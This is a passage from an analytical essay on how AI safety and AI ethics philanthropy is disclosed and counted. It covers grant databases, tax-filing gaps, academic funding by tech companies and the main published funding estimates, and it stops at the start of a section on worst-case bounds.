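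Donor-advised funds can also hide the recipient. In *Legacy Foundations Love Listing Out Their Grants. Billionaire Givers?*, Kavate (2024) sorted billionaires by how openly they give, drawing mostly on funders of climate work. He reports that 99% of the grants from Google co-founder Larry Page's foundation had gone to donor-advised funds in recent years. The foundation's public return shows only the transfers to those funds, so outsiders can't tell which charities received the money or whether any of it has left the funds. Ohio State News reports that almost 40% of donor-advised funds pay out nothing in a given year.

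Philanthropists who give through a limited liability company don't have to file a public return. Some publish a list of grants anyway, but as Kavate notes, nobody can check it against a tax filing. They can also withdraw the list. Arnold Ventures, which gives through several legal entities, took down a database that covered more than its foundation's grants, explaining that few people used it. When a donor gives through both a foundation and other entities, the foundation's return shows only part of the total. In 2022 Michael Bloomberg's foundation reported $977 million in grants, while his philanthropic operation as a whole gave $1.7 billion, so the foundation's return left out about 43% of the money.

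Advocacy groups have the weakest duty to identify their donors. Since May 2020, US social welfare organisations and trade associations, which fall under sections 501(c)(4) and 501(c)(6) of the tax code, have not had to give the IRS their donors' names. Inside Political Law's *Reporting Donors' Names to IRS No Longer Required for Certain Nonprofits* (2020) explains that they must still report the size of each large contribution and keep the names in case the IRS examines them. Such a group campaigning for or against an AI bill can therefore report a $1 million contribution without naming the donor. Political organisations under section 527, by contrast, must name their contributors publicly.

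A foreign foundation can also omit the grant list from Form 990-PF if at least 85% of its support, apart from investment income, has always come from outside the United States. This matters for AI safety because some sizeable safety funders are not American. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit, made about $30 million in AI safety grants in 2025, according to a 2026 digest of safety funders. US law would require an American foundation that gave away the same amount to publish every recipient, but would not require this of a foreign foundation with foreign donors, though the law of its own country might.

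### What a purpose field reveals

Even a complete list of grants may not show what the money was for. The IRS tells charities to avoid general terms when they describe a grant's purpose, but it lists "general support" as an example of a specific description. A charity can therefore follow the instructions without disclosing whether a grant was for safety or ethics work.

How much an undisclosed purpose matters depends on the recipient. Longterm Wiki's *Kairos — General Support* reproduces Open Philanthropy's description of a $195,000 grant from June 2025. In it, Kairos is described as an AI safety organisation that does research and builds infrastructure to help society through the transition to very powerful AI. The description doesn't include how Kairos would use the money, but the grant is still easy to classify because all of that work belongs to AI safety. If a grant to the International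 Association for Safe and Ethical AI were labelled only "general support", readers couldn't tell whether it was for safety or ethics.

A grant's purpose line can identify a beneficiary that the recipient field leaves out. The Ford Foundation's database lists the Fund for Constitutional Government as the recipient of a $209,000 grant from 2018, on a subject unrelated to AI. According to the purpose line, the money is core support for the FACT Coalition and its work on tax transparency and the disclosure of who owns companies. Without that line, a reader who sorted by recipient would have credited the money to the wrong organisation and might have guessed that it paid for work on the constitution.

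The other fields in Ford's database reveal much less. The Ford Foundation lists a $600,000 grant to Candid, a non-profit that compiles data on foundations, as approved in January 2026 and ending in December 2027, with the type "Regular" and the topic "Philanthropy". The dates show that the grant covers two years, so a table for 2026 should perhaps include only half of it. But the type and topic don't show whether the money is for a study of foundations' AI grants or a new computer system. Ford also changed its programme structure in 2018 and labelled some older grants "Other Grantmaking", so its programme headings are a poor basis for long-term comparisons.

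### How funders publish their grants

Coefficient Giving, the largest safety funder, voluntarily publishes most of its grants. *Our Process for Publishing Grants* describes separate databases for its funds, which feature "the vast majority" of their grants. Entries usually appear within a few months. In rare cases, it leaves a grant out because publicity could endanger the recipient, invade the recipient's privacy or make the work much less effective. It may also publish contracts that resemble grants, such as payments for publicly available research, but it does not promise to publish them all.

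These databases now give less information about each grant than they used to. From 2012 to mid-2025 the organisation wrote a page with a short summary for most grants, and then it stopped. According to Open Philanthropy's *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages*, the communications team drafted the text, the staff member who had investigated the grant approved it, and the recipient sometimes suggested corrections. Publication could be slow because some recipients asked for a delay and staff had a backlog. The summaries were still the best evidence of what many grants paid for, so safety grants from 2026 will be harder to sort by type of work than grants from 2023.

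The 2026 digest of safety funders credits Coefficient Giving with $400 million in AI safety grants in 2025, based on 226 database entries in two funds. That total leaves out non-public grants, and the digest's author did not know how much they came to. If they made up 5% of the organisation's AI safety money, they came to about $21 million, and at 10%, about $44 million. Either sum exceeds the $18 million that Humanity AI's pooled fund has awarded or set aside so far. "The vast majority" may refer to the number of grants rather than their value, in which case a few large unpublished grants could add up to more than 10% of the money.

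Other safety funders leave different information undisclosed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund names its donor and recipients, but it can be unclear what its general support was used for and how much its matching pledges finally paid. EA Funds, a group of funds linked to effective altruism, lists the fund, the recipient, the amount and a project summary for each of its "public grants", according to *EA Funds has a public grants database*. The word "public" implies that it also makes grants it does not list. The database replaced longer reports in which fund managers explained their reasoning, because these took too long to write.

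Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors and recommends grants for them to make, so the money often comes from one of its clients. Longview reported on its website that it had moved $89 million as of the end of 2025 and $266 million as of June 2026. A running total can show that giving is growing quickly, but not which clients gave the money or whether those clients are also among the recipients' other listed donors.

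On the ethics side, Kavate found that almost every large, long-established foundation has a public grants database. Ford, MacArthur and Packard are private foundations, so anyone can also check their databases against their tax returns, though Kavate warns that the returns become available only a few years later. A big grant from one of them is therefore unlikely to stay hidden permanently. These records don't make the foundations' joint promises easy to check, because outsiders might be unable to add up Humanity AI's unspecified "aligned" grants even if all of them were public.

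The two sides therefore don't divide neatly into open and secretive funders. Kavate places Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's main backer, in his most transparent group, alongside the Gates Foundation. But much safety money also passes through advisers, regranting funds and foreign organisations, and a US foundation's tax return gives at best part of that record. The law requires fuller disclosure of ethics money from the big foundations, but not of ethics money from technology companies, as a study of university researchers shows.

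### The funding of computer science faculty

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) investigated how many academics had taken money from large technology companies. It compared the companies' support for research with that of the tobacco industry, which had paid for academic work partly to cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer. Court cases eventually exposed the tobacco companies' internal documents. Abdalla and Abdalla had no such documents for technology companies and did not claim to prove that these companies intended to manipulate research, but they argued that the funding could still influence academics.

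They took the tenure-track researchers from the faculty lists of the computer science departments at the University of Toronto, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Stanford and Berkeley. They then searched the professors' websites and CVs for awards or grants from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI. For each professor they recorded "yes", "no" or, if the professor had not published enough information to tell, "unknown". Professors counted as AI ethics faculty if they had at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020.

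The four departments had 49 AI ethics faculty, with 10 at Toronto, 9 at MIT, 11 at Stanford and 19 at Berkeley. Funding was known for 33 of them, of whom 19 (58%) had at some point received money directly from one of the companies. The share among all 49 could be anywhere from 39% (19 of 49), if none of the 16 with unknown funding had received company money, to 71% (35 of 49), if all of them had.

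The table shows the same calculation for the study's other groups. The last row also counts professors who had worked for one of the companies or received funding from one for their graduate study or early research.

| Group | Yes | No | Unknown | Share of known | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science faculty | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29% | 73% |
| AI faculty | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36% | 74% |
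| AI ethics faculty | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39% | 71% |
| AI ethics faculty, any financial tie | 32 | 1 | 16 | 97% | 65% | 98% |

Abdalla and Abdalla wrote that a majority of AI ethics faculty look to these companies for money. For that to be true of a majority of all 49 professors, at least six of the 16 whose funding is unknown must have received some. This is quite plausible, but the data do not establish it. The share in the known group could be too high, because professors who win a company award may be more likely to list their awards online, or too low, because those with company money may prefer not to advertise it.

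The upper limit of 71% may also be too low. The researchers treated every published CV as complete but acknowledged that some people might have left awards out, so some of the 14 professors marked "no" could belong under "yes". The lower limit of 39% does not have this problem because it relies only on funding that the researchers found.

Missing disclosures create the most uncertainty in estimates for small groups. At MIT, two AI ethics professors had received company money, two had not and five were unknown, so the share who had could be anywhere from 22% to 78%. At Stanford the range is 55% to 82%, so a majority had company funding even if none of the unknown cases did.

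Among known cases, the share with direct funding is higher for ethics faculty than for computer science faculty as a whole, but it is 58% for both ethics faculty and AI faculty in general. Abdalla and Abdalla included the AI group because companies might be paying for AI research of every kind, and their direct funding figures show no sign that companies favoured ethics researchers over other AI researchers. The wider test found ties for 97% of known ethics faculty and 88% of known AI faculty, though the ranges again overlap once the unknown cases are included. The 88% is taken from the totals in the printed table for AI faculty, because its rows for Stanford and Berkeley mistakenly repeat those for ethics faculty and do not fit the totals.

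The study has two larger limits for comparing safety and ethics funding. It counts people rather than dollars, so a small prize from years ago counts as much as a grant that pays for a whole laboratory. And it counts a machine learning researcher with a single paper on fairness as ethics faculty, although almost all of that person's company money might pay for something else. The four departments are also unusually rich and prestigious, as Abdalla and Abdalla note, and the sample leaves out the philosophers, lawyers and sociologists who do much of the work in AI ethics.

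Still, the results suggest that totals based on foundation grants miss a source of money for ethics researchers. Some of this money is disclosed. For example, Amazon and the National Science Foundation (NSF) sponsored a $20 million programme on fairness in AI, the same size as NSF's later safety programme. But an analyst who relies on professors' websites for the rest will find no funding information for a third of the AI ethics faculty in this sample, or for 44% of all the computer scientists.

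### Conferences and journals

Conferences could fill part of the gap by requiring authors and organisers to disclose their funding. Abdalla and Abdalla found that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had at least two large technology companies among its top sponsors every year from 2015. Of its workshops on ethics or fairness between 2015 and 2019, all but one had an organiser who worked, or had recently worked, at such a company. The exception, on AI in finance, featured heads of AI from four big banks.

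FAccT, the main conference on fairness and accountability in computing, took company money in each of the three years that Abdalla and Abdalla examined. Google sponsored it all three times, and Microsoft and Facebook twice each. Its organisers published a statement on sponsorship and financial support, but Abdalla and Abdalla doubted that such a policy could prevent unconscious bias among attendees.

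A conference's list of sponsors names the companies that supported the event, but not which authors those companies funded, how much each author received or what the money was for. Adding company grants to a total for AI ethics would require a statement from every author, ideally with an amount. A conference might reasonably decline to ask for amounts, since they would add little to what the company's name already reveals about bias. Conflict-of-interest rules are therefore unlikely to produce the data needed to compare funding, even if every author follows them.

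Voluntary disclosure in other publications has been unreliable. Abdalla and Abdalla cite reports of academics who took positions that suited a company, received industry funding, and then published similar papers without mentioning the money. Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, cited a Google-funded paper to Congress without disclosing the funding. Abdalla and Abdalla also reviewed opinion and commentary articles in *Nature* and *Science*. Of the 17 on the social effects of AI, ten had at least one author with a past or present financial tie to one of the 14 companies.

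Abdalla and Abdalla argued that disclosure only tells readers that a conflict of interest exists, and that the real remedy is to cut or severely limit academics' financial ties to the industry. They admitted that critics often need a company's permission to study its systems, and hoped that legislation could force companies to give independent researchers access. Disclosure still helps with counting money, because a reader who learns that Microsoft paid for a fairness study can at least attribute it to the right funder.

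### Reasons for privacy and for openness

Funders have some good reasons to withhold information. Holden Karnofsky, then the head of Open Philanthropy, gave several in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* (2016), when the organisation decided to explain fewer of its grants. He wrote that publishing even a grant's date, amount and recipient could reveal the organisation's tactics on a contested issue and help opponents prepare. Some grants could also attract harassment, or look bad without a long explanation. He expected such cases to be rare, and planned to delay publishing those grants until the organisation had worked out how to explain them.

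Time was another reason. Karnofsky and his colleagues had spent a great deal of it, including more than 70 hours of his own, on two blog posts that only outlined why they thought AI risk was a good cause for philanthropy. He found that general readers rarely offered useful criticism, so the organisation relied on specialists for that. This is a reasonable argument against writing an essay about every grant, but a much weaker one against adding a line to a database, which takes minutes.

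The IRS gave similar reasons when it stopped collecting the names of advocacy groups' donors. *IRS Finalizes Regulations Eliminating Donor Disclosure Requirement for Certain Tax Exempt Organizations*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, reports that federal and state officials had sometimes released names by accident, which could expose donors to harassment. The agency also said that it did not need the names for its own work. That may be true, but researchers and voters use the same information for other purposes, and the change does not help them find out who is paying for a campaign.

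EA Funds hoped its public database would make it more accountable to donors and help applicants judge whether their ideas were in scope. Karnofsky wanted other philanthropists to learn from Open Philanthropy's reasoning and mistakes. Openness also lets outsiders look for conflicts of interest, which are a serious concern in a community as closely connected as AI safety. Open Philanthropy used to publish its staff's relationships with grant recipients. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, it generally stopped in August 2017 and removed most of the old disclosures, partly because it thought some of them intruded on people's privacy.

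Much of this disagreement is about names and plans, which are hardly needed to compare totals. Each year, a funder could publish the combined value of its withheld grants in broad areas such as AI safety and AI ethics, and still protect every recipient. If it had withheld only one or two grants in an area, the total might reveal who received them, so it could publish a range or wait a year. For Coefficient Giving, one such figure would replace a guess of $21 million or $44 million.

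## Published estimates and what each one counts

Several people and organisations have published estimates of AI safety funding since 2017. There are fewer figures for AI ethics, and most are pledges or examples. None of the estimates was designed to compare the two fields, and their definitions differ.

### The claims of imbalance

On the ethics side, Timnit Gebru argued in Wired's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022) that wealthy effective altruists finance AI safety and use their money to steer AI research in ways that harm marginalised groups. Her most detailed example was OpenAI, whose founders had committed $1 billion to it. She also cited a conference workshop on AI safety that offered $100,000 in best-paper prizes, and Anthropic, which had raised $704 million, mostly from billionaires such as Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried.

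Gebru was writing about influence and gave no total for either field, so her figures can't be used to work out how much more one receives. The $704 million bought shares in Anthropic, which builds and sells AI models. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that Anthropic contributes $6.2 million to $32 million a year to safety research, less than 5% of that investment. OpenAI's $1 billion was a pledge, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) reports that OpenAI received about $137 million in donations in its first four years.

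Counting the whole investment still makes sense for Gebru's argument, because she objects to companies building large models in the name of safety. But the investors' other interests don't determine what Anthropic's money pays for. The Omidyar Network, which funds much ethics work, bought a stake in Anthropic in 2024 with the stated goal of maintaining ethical commitments. Sorting strictly by funder would classify that stake as ethics money.

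McAleese holds roughly the opposite view. He considers research on existential risk more neglected than work on nearer-term problems, and expects issues such as unemployment, bias and misinformation to attract more resources because they are more visible. He did not test this, since he deliberately left spending on those issues out of his count.

More recent statements from each side describe a funding shortage without comparing the two fields. The Chronicle of Philanthropy wrote in February 2025 that "only a tiny sliver of philanthropy" goes to governing technology, for example through tools that detect deepfakes or audit AI models. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* says that work on global catastrophes receives relatively little philanthropic and institutional funding. Both claims can be true, because each compares a small field with something much larger.

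Some safety funders now expect the shortage of money to end. The 2026 announcement *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes a bet that a lot of philanthropic money will soon reach a field with too few organisations to use it.

### Three counts of safety funding

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) gives $1.75 million for 2014, $3.28 million for 2015 and $6.56 million for 2016, and forecasts $10.5 million for 2017. Later writers usually give about $9 million for 2017. One gives the figure as $9.09 million and dates it to 2018, so it probably comes from a revised version.

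The Centre for Effective Altruism counted the budgets of organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. It chose projects that described themselves as AI safety or that people in the field considered AI safety. If only part of an organisation's work was relevant, it estimated the relevant share from the organisation's projects. It excluded near-term AI policy, and mainstream computer science on subjects such as auditing and transparency.

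Despite this narrow definition, the count includes some ethics work. The centre listed ethics research, outreach and rationality training among the functions that had recently appeared in the safety community. The centre would have excluded an audit of biased software by people outside that community. One organisation that taught rationality may have accounted for more than a tenth of all spending.

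The centre tried to record money when the work took place, not when a funder announced a grant. It assumed that researchers spent none of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. To avoid double counting, it credited regranted money to the organisation that did the work. For example, a research centre at Oxford that had received money from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy through the Future of Life Institute appeared only once. The count came with a warning that some duplicates might remain.

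For companies, the centre multiplied a rough number of researchers by $300,000, which included overheads and computing. This could make the field seem to grow faster than it did, because when a researcher moved from a poorly funded non-profit to OpenAI, the estimated cost could rise about tenfold even if the research stayed the same.

McAleese used the grant databases of Open Philanthropy and other funders instead. He counted research on reducing risks from advanced AI, and explicitly left out labour effects, fairness, privacy, ethics and disinformation. For 2023 he attributed about $46 million to Open Philanthropy, $30 million to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $4.3 million to the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller fund linked to effective altruism. He estimated the last figure by assuming that about two-thirds of that fund's grants concerned AI safety.

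Unlike the 2017 count, McAleese's chart records the full value of a multi-year grant in the year of the award. Open Philanthropy's five-year, $11 million grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, therefore appears entirely in 2021 rather than as $2.2 million in each of five years. This is one reason the annual figures rise and fall sharply.

McAleese removed Open Philanthropy's donations to the Long-Term Future Fund to avoid counting them twice. He mentions no similar correction for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's donations to it. He also estimates that members of Giving What We Can, who pledge part of their income to charity, give $1 million a year to AI safety. Some of that money may also pass through the Long-Term Future Fund, but he does not correct for this.

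In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received a $665 million donation in cryptocurrency, about twice Open Philanthropy's total spending on AI safety before and since. McAleese left it out of the chart, which is sensible for a measure of yearly activity because the institute had not spent most of the money on research that year, but a count of donations received would include it.

McAleese listed other funding sources, some annual and some not. The $32 million estimate for company spending is annual, while OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants were a single $10 million programme. The United Kingdom's £100 million taskforce appears in his text but not in his closing summary. A reader later combined his figures with other sources in a table that gave a total of $169 million, until another reader pointed out that the rows added up to $189 million.

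The third estimate is the 2026 digest of safety funders mentioned earlier. It lists eleven funders and the amounts they gave, which its author says are often best guesses from public information. The amounts for 2025 total roughly $550 million, and Coefficient Giving accounts for $400 million of that, or nearly three-quarters. The digest covers only grantmaking, so it leaves out company salaries, government institutes and ordinary academic funding.

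The digest forecast that Coefficient Giving would give $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, about as much as the organisation reportedly gave in 2025 to all causes, including global health and farm animals.

Some of the other forecasts are simple extrapolations. The digest's figure of about $350 million for Longview Philanthropy in 2026 doubles the growth in its running total over the first half of the year. A few large donations in the spring could have made that half-year unusual.

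Some money appears in more than one row of the digest, for example when Coefficient Giving supports another funder on the list. The digest's author acknowledged this but thought it had little effect on the overall picture. The row for the Survival and Flourishing Fund also appears to include money for other causes. It gives $35 million for 2025, close to the fund's total recommendations, although an analysis by cause area found that only about $29.4 million went to AI.

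### What the "GCR Opportunities" fund pays for

Coefficient Giving's $400 million comes from two funds, Navigating Transformative AI and Global Catastrophic Risks (GCR) Opportunities. The first is dedicated to AI. According to Coefficient Giving, the second supports work on global catastrophes that its dedicated AI and biosecurity funds don't cover.

That work includes academic research, fellowships, help for people who want to change careers, and projects that strengthen the effective altruism movement. A student who takes a course on global catastrophes might later work on AI, pandemics or neither, but the course costs the same in each case. CSDE (2026), a research centre at the University of Washington, circulated a Coefficient Giving call for similar programmes and events on subjects such as effective altruism, biosecurity and forecasting.

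The fund could reasonably be included because Coefficient Giving focuses mainly on AI and biological risks, and many of the people it trains go into AI safety. But counting all of it treats a general programme as one devoted to AI safety. If the fund supplied a quarter of the $400 million and half of that money had nothing to do with AI, the safety total would fall by $50 million, which is more than the digest lists for the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

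The fund's page reports more than $400 million given, a figure easily confused with the digest's. The page covers one fund over several years, whereas the digest covers two funds in 2025. Comparing McAleese's $46 million for 2023 with the digest's $400 million for 2025 suggests a nearly ninefold increase, but the choice of funds may exaggerate this growth, since some of the grants in the newer figure might not have met McAleese's definition.

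### Ethics pledges and examples

A widely repeated estimate of funding for AI ethics comes from a July 2023 article in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good*, which reports that donors had committed "hundreds of millions" of dollars to ethical AI. The Associated Press distributed the article to other outlets, and The Star republished it as *Foundations seek to advance AI for good*, so the two are one piece of evidence. The article gives examples and is not a survey with a sample and a total.

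The Chronicle of Philanthropy grouped "ethical A.I." with "technology for good", which often means using AI for some other social purpose. Sorting the amounts in the article shows how much this grouping matters.

| Purpose | Examples | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Studying or reducing AI's harms | Gebru's institute, $3.7 million; the Algorithmic Justice League, at least $1.9 million; an MIT and Harvard initiative, $26 million; two Kavli Foundation centres, $3 million; a Georgetown institute, $30 million | At least $64.6 million |
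| Developing or using AI | Schmidt Futures, $125 million and $148 million; the McGovern Foundation, $40 million; Salesforce, $2 million | $315 million |
| Reducing existential risk | Elon Musk's gift to the Future of Life Institute | $10 million |

The named ethics grants add up to about $65 million over several years. The Chronicle did not claim to list every grant, so the true amount could be in the hundreds of millions. But its examples reach hundreds of millions only if money for developing and using AI is counted too. Even the first row overcounts, because AI was just one of the priorities at the two Kavli centres.

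The dates are uncertain too. The 2023 article describes the $26 million for the MIT and Harvard initiative as money received between 2017 and 2022, while The Chronicle of Philanthropy wrote in 2025 that the initiative had raised it by 2017. An annual table could list the full sum under one year or spread it over six.

The Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* gives a larger figure. In November 2023 ten American foundations announced contributions of more than $200 million towards reducing AI's harms and promoting responsible use. They gave no period for this spending, so it could mean $200 million in one year or $40 million a year for five years.

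The $200 million pledge may not all have been new money. The Ford Foundation cited ongoing work that built on years of investment as an example of what the pledge covered. According to Devex's *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use*, some of the funders had already begun to distribute grants. Several of the pledge's funders, including Packard and MacArthur, later joined Humanity AI, so adding the two announced totals may count some grants twice.

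The $200 million was not all for ethics either. One of the five areas was using AI to improve people's lives, and another included interpretability, which safety researchers also study. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *10 Foundations Pool $200 Million for Efforts to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also lists misuse and international security as concerns. Classifying the whole sum as ethics funding therefore depends mainly on who the funders are.

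The 2023 study that Häggström cited gives more precise figures, but far fewer of them. It lists eleven Ford and MacArthur grants to three organisations that study AI's present harms: Gebru's institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and AI for the People. The grants, made between 2019 and 2023, total $6.76 million.

That list was meant to check whether these groups found it harder to raise money after extreme risks gained attention in spring 2023. They did not appear to, as the listed awards were worth $3.07 million in 2021 and $3.28 million in 2023. The sample is too small to rule out later effects, especially since foundations may take months to approve a grant. The 2023 awards would also pay for two or three years of work, so they were worth only about $1.4 million a year.

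The list would be far too low as an estimate of all ethics funding. Gebru's institute raised $3.7 million from five funders at its launch, but the list covers only two of them, whose 2021 grants account for $2 million. It also leaves out other recipients. For example, Ford approved $400,000 in August 2023 for a programme on openness and transparency in AI, according to the Ford Foundation's *Partnership on AI to Benefit People and Society*.

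### The McGovern Foundation's $75.8 million

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation comes from the fortune of a technology publisher and supports what it calls AI for public purpose. Its *As the World Races to Accelerate AI* reports $75.8 million in 2025 across 149 grants, slightly more than the $73.5 million for 144 organisations in the foundation's *Redefining AI Innovation With Social Purpose* (2024). Someone looking for a large ethics funder could easily count either sum as ethics funding.

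The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation publishes the recipient, amount and purpose of every 2025 grant. The following table sorts the grants by main purpose, and readers can check it against the foundation's descriptions. Many of those descriptions are only one line long, so another reader would classify some grants differently.

| Main purpose | Grants | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governing AI or protecting people from its harms | 22 | $9.4 million | 12% |
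| Teaching people about AI or reporting on it | 26 | $9.0 million | 12% |
| Using AI or data for social programmes, and other work | 101 | $57.4 million | 76% |

The first group includes $500,000 for the American Civil Liberties Union's foundation to analyse AI policy and test for online discrimination, and $750,000 for Amnesty International's work on automated government and AI advocacy. The last group includes $900,000 to forecast renewable energy in India and $700,000 for a tool that scores patients' risk of HIV. The projects in the last group may be excellent, but they address harm from climate change or disease, not from AI.

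Some grants in the last group have an ethics component. One supports unbiased AI tools for lending, and another collects speech in Caribbean dialects so that voice products work for more people. Counting every doubtful case as ethics would raise the ethics share, though probably not to half. A few grants in the first group could also count as safety, such as a $400,000 grant to evaluate and reduce the risks of large language models.

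Devex's *McGovern Foundation’s AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* gives examples that fit this sorting, including advice for farmers and forecasts of medical needs in disasters. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's own categories are less useful for separating ethics from the use of AI. The foundation's *Our Grants*, for example, lists a project on AI-assisted emergency dispatch under "Solidarity".

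The same distinction applies to much larger pledges. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* mentions a separate group, including the Gates Foundation and Ballmer Group, that plans to spend $1 billion over 15 years on AI tools for public defenders, parole officers and social workers. Counting that pledge as ethics funding would add about $67 million a year to the total, even though the money is for building tools rather than for ethics work such as research on whether they treat defendants fairly.

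### A wider count by keyword

The closest thing to a systematic total is *AIMS Philanthropy Project* (Herzog, Naik and Khan, 2021), which counts philanthropic money for AI, machine learning and data science in several collections of grants and news reports. It does not separate safety from ethics, or either from the development and use of AI.

In Open Philanthropy's database, the category for risks from advanced AI contained $128.01 million in grants. Herzog and colleagues then searched the names and descriptions of grants in other categories and checked some by hand, which added $38.96 million, or 30%. Some of the added money was for global catastrophic risks, but some was for land use or farm animals, where machine learning may have been only a research method.

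Their largest total, $2.22 billion, came from donations reported in the Chronicle of Philanthropy. This total is a poor guide to funding for either field. The largest recipient was MIT, which received $350 million from the financier Stephen Schwarzman for a college of computing. The second-largest entry was $300 million from the Knight Foundation, with "Support Local Journalism" listed as the recipient. The published categories add up to only about $1.91 billion, and Herzog and colleagues do not explain the difference.

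The study also drew on GuideStar, a database of non-profits that now belongs to Candid. Candid's data could support a broader count, but there appears to be no published total from it that separates safety from ethics. To produce one, someone would have to read each grant's purpose, because a search for "artificial intelligence" would return both a grant for a chatbot that helps tenants and a grant for studying whether the chatbot discriminates.

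### Does related academic work count?

Most safety totals leave out academics who work on related problems for their own reasons. In 2020, Gavin Leech argued in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* that leaving them out makes the field look more neglected than it is. Academia is so much larger than the safety community that its work could matter even if only a small share is relevant.

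Leech defined AI safety as anything that helps people control AI that is at least as capable as humans. He estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. He divided their work into research that makes AI more capable and research that makes current systems safer, and noted that the two overlap. Making a model resistant to noise, for instance, improves both its performance and its safety.

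His formula for the relevant share of academic AI research is:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of work on capabilities, and CS is the part of that work that also helps with short-term safety. S is the share of work directly on short-term safety. SL is the part of short-term safety work that also helps with the long-term problem.

For example, suppose there are 90,000 researchers, C is 90%, CS is 5%, S is 5% and SL is 10%. The relevant share is then 0.95%, or the work of 855 people. Leech treated a unit of this work as 80% less effective than work aimed directly at advanced AI, which leaves the equivalent of 171 people. For comparison, one review of safety research published in 2019 included about 110 researchers, most of them in or near the effective altruism community.

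These percentages are invented, and Leech stressed that his own estimates were very uncertain. SL appears in both parts of the formula, so the whole result depends on it. If only 1% of short-term safety work helped with advanced AI, the example would give 17 people instead of 171. If none of it did, the academic contribution would be zero however many researchers there were.

Leech had some evidence for a positive value. He named academic ideas that safety researchers later used, such as inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers goals from behaviour. Transparency research was also central to six of eleven current proposals for aligning advanced AI.

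In the main reply, a commenter who posts as Buck said that alignment probably needs people who focus on it, and that researchers working on other problems rarely help with the hardest parts. He gave Leech's estimate of the relative contributions about a 30% chance of being roughly right. He guessed that the safety community did about 70% of the work, weighted by value. In the example above, a 70% share would require a discount of roughly 95% instead of 80%.

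Buck also pointed out that the nine academic contributions Leech listed spanned about two decades. Buck considered two results by the safety community in 2019 alone more important than any of them. Leech answered that the nine were only examples he happened to know. Another commenter compared Leech's argument to saying that animal welfare is not neglected because many academics study animals. Their research may be useful, but few of them are trying to improve the lives of farm animals.

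Leech accepted that safety remained neglected relative to its importance, so he and his critics mostly disagreed about how much indirect work is worth. The answer greatly affects any total in dollars. McAleese estimated that academia contributed between $220,000 a year, counting only academics in the effective altruism community, and $64 million a year, counting others as well. His cautious best guess was $1 million, because he thought effective altruist funders already paid for most academic safety groups.

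For 2023 he raised this to $11 million by adding half of the NSF's $20 million safety programme. Open Philanthropy funded a quarter of that programme, so about $2.5 million of the $11 million could also appear among its own grants.

Leech's list of relevant academic research includes parts of algorithmic fairness, so a university project on discrimination could add to the safety total even if its researchers thought of it as ethics. A fair comparison would have to count indirect work for ethics too, including research by labour economists, lawyers and sociologists that may be just as useful without mentioning AI ethics. Otherwise, the method alone would create an imbalance between the two fields.

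### Which side is easier to count?

Safety grants from foundations are probably easier to find than ethics grants. One funder supplies most of the known safety money and has a fund named after advanced AI, and several smaller funders specialise in safety. An analyst can cover most of this funding by reading eleven sets of records.

Ethics grants are spread among foundations that also work on democracy, poverty and civil rights. Ford files its grant to Partnership on AI under "Technology". The Packard Foundation lists a $200,000 grant to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, to study AI's benefits and risks for democracy, under a heading about democracy and rights. The MacArthur Foundation records a $300,000 grant in 2025 for the general operations of Black in AI, a group that wants more Black people to take part in developing and regulating AI. A search for "AI ethics" in the headings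 or purposes of these grants would find none of them.

The figures from Herzog and colleagues fit this explanation. The AI category accounted for 77% of the AI-related money they found at Open Philanthropy. At the Rockefeller Foundation, an older and more general funder, the nearest category, "Data & Technology", accounted for $19.93 million of the $56.42 million they found, or 35%. These shares cover the development and use of AI as well as its risks, and two foundations are a small sample, but the difference suggests that more AI-related money falls outside the obvious category at a general foundation.

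Recent changes may make safety money even easier to identify. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for work on AI, pandemics and other risks, so McAleese had to guess the AI share. EA Funds is replacing it with the Transformative AI Fund, which will mainly fund technical AI safety and AI governance. The new fund will still make some grants on other subjects, including whether digital minds can have feelings.

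This advantage applies mainly to grants. Company budgets, giving by donor advisers' clients and related academic work are hard to count for both safety and ethics. A specialised funder's label can also include too much, as the GCR Opportunities fund shows. For ethics, a broad label such as "AI for good" can make the total too high while grants under other headings make it too low, and these errors may not cancel out.

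Even a search for the exact phrase "AI safety" can return grants for something else. One McGovern grant of $300,000 went to a journalism school's foundation for an "AI safety assistant for journalists", which appears to be an AI tool that advises reporters on their own safety.

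## The comparison under different definitions

No published total covers both AI safety and AI ethics, so a comparison has to combine figures from several sources and allow for money that nobody can assign to either field. Worst-case bounds show how far that money could move the result. The break-even share is the fraction of it that would have to belong to the trailing field for the two fields to be equal.

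### Worst-case bounds and the break-even share

Let S be the money that clearly goes to safety, E the money that clearly goes to ethics, M the money in mixed grants and U the undisclosed money. The ratio of safety to ethics funding is lowest if all the mixed and undisclosed money went to ethics, and highest if it all went to safety:

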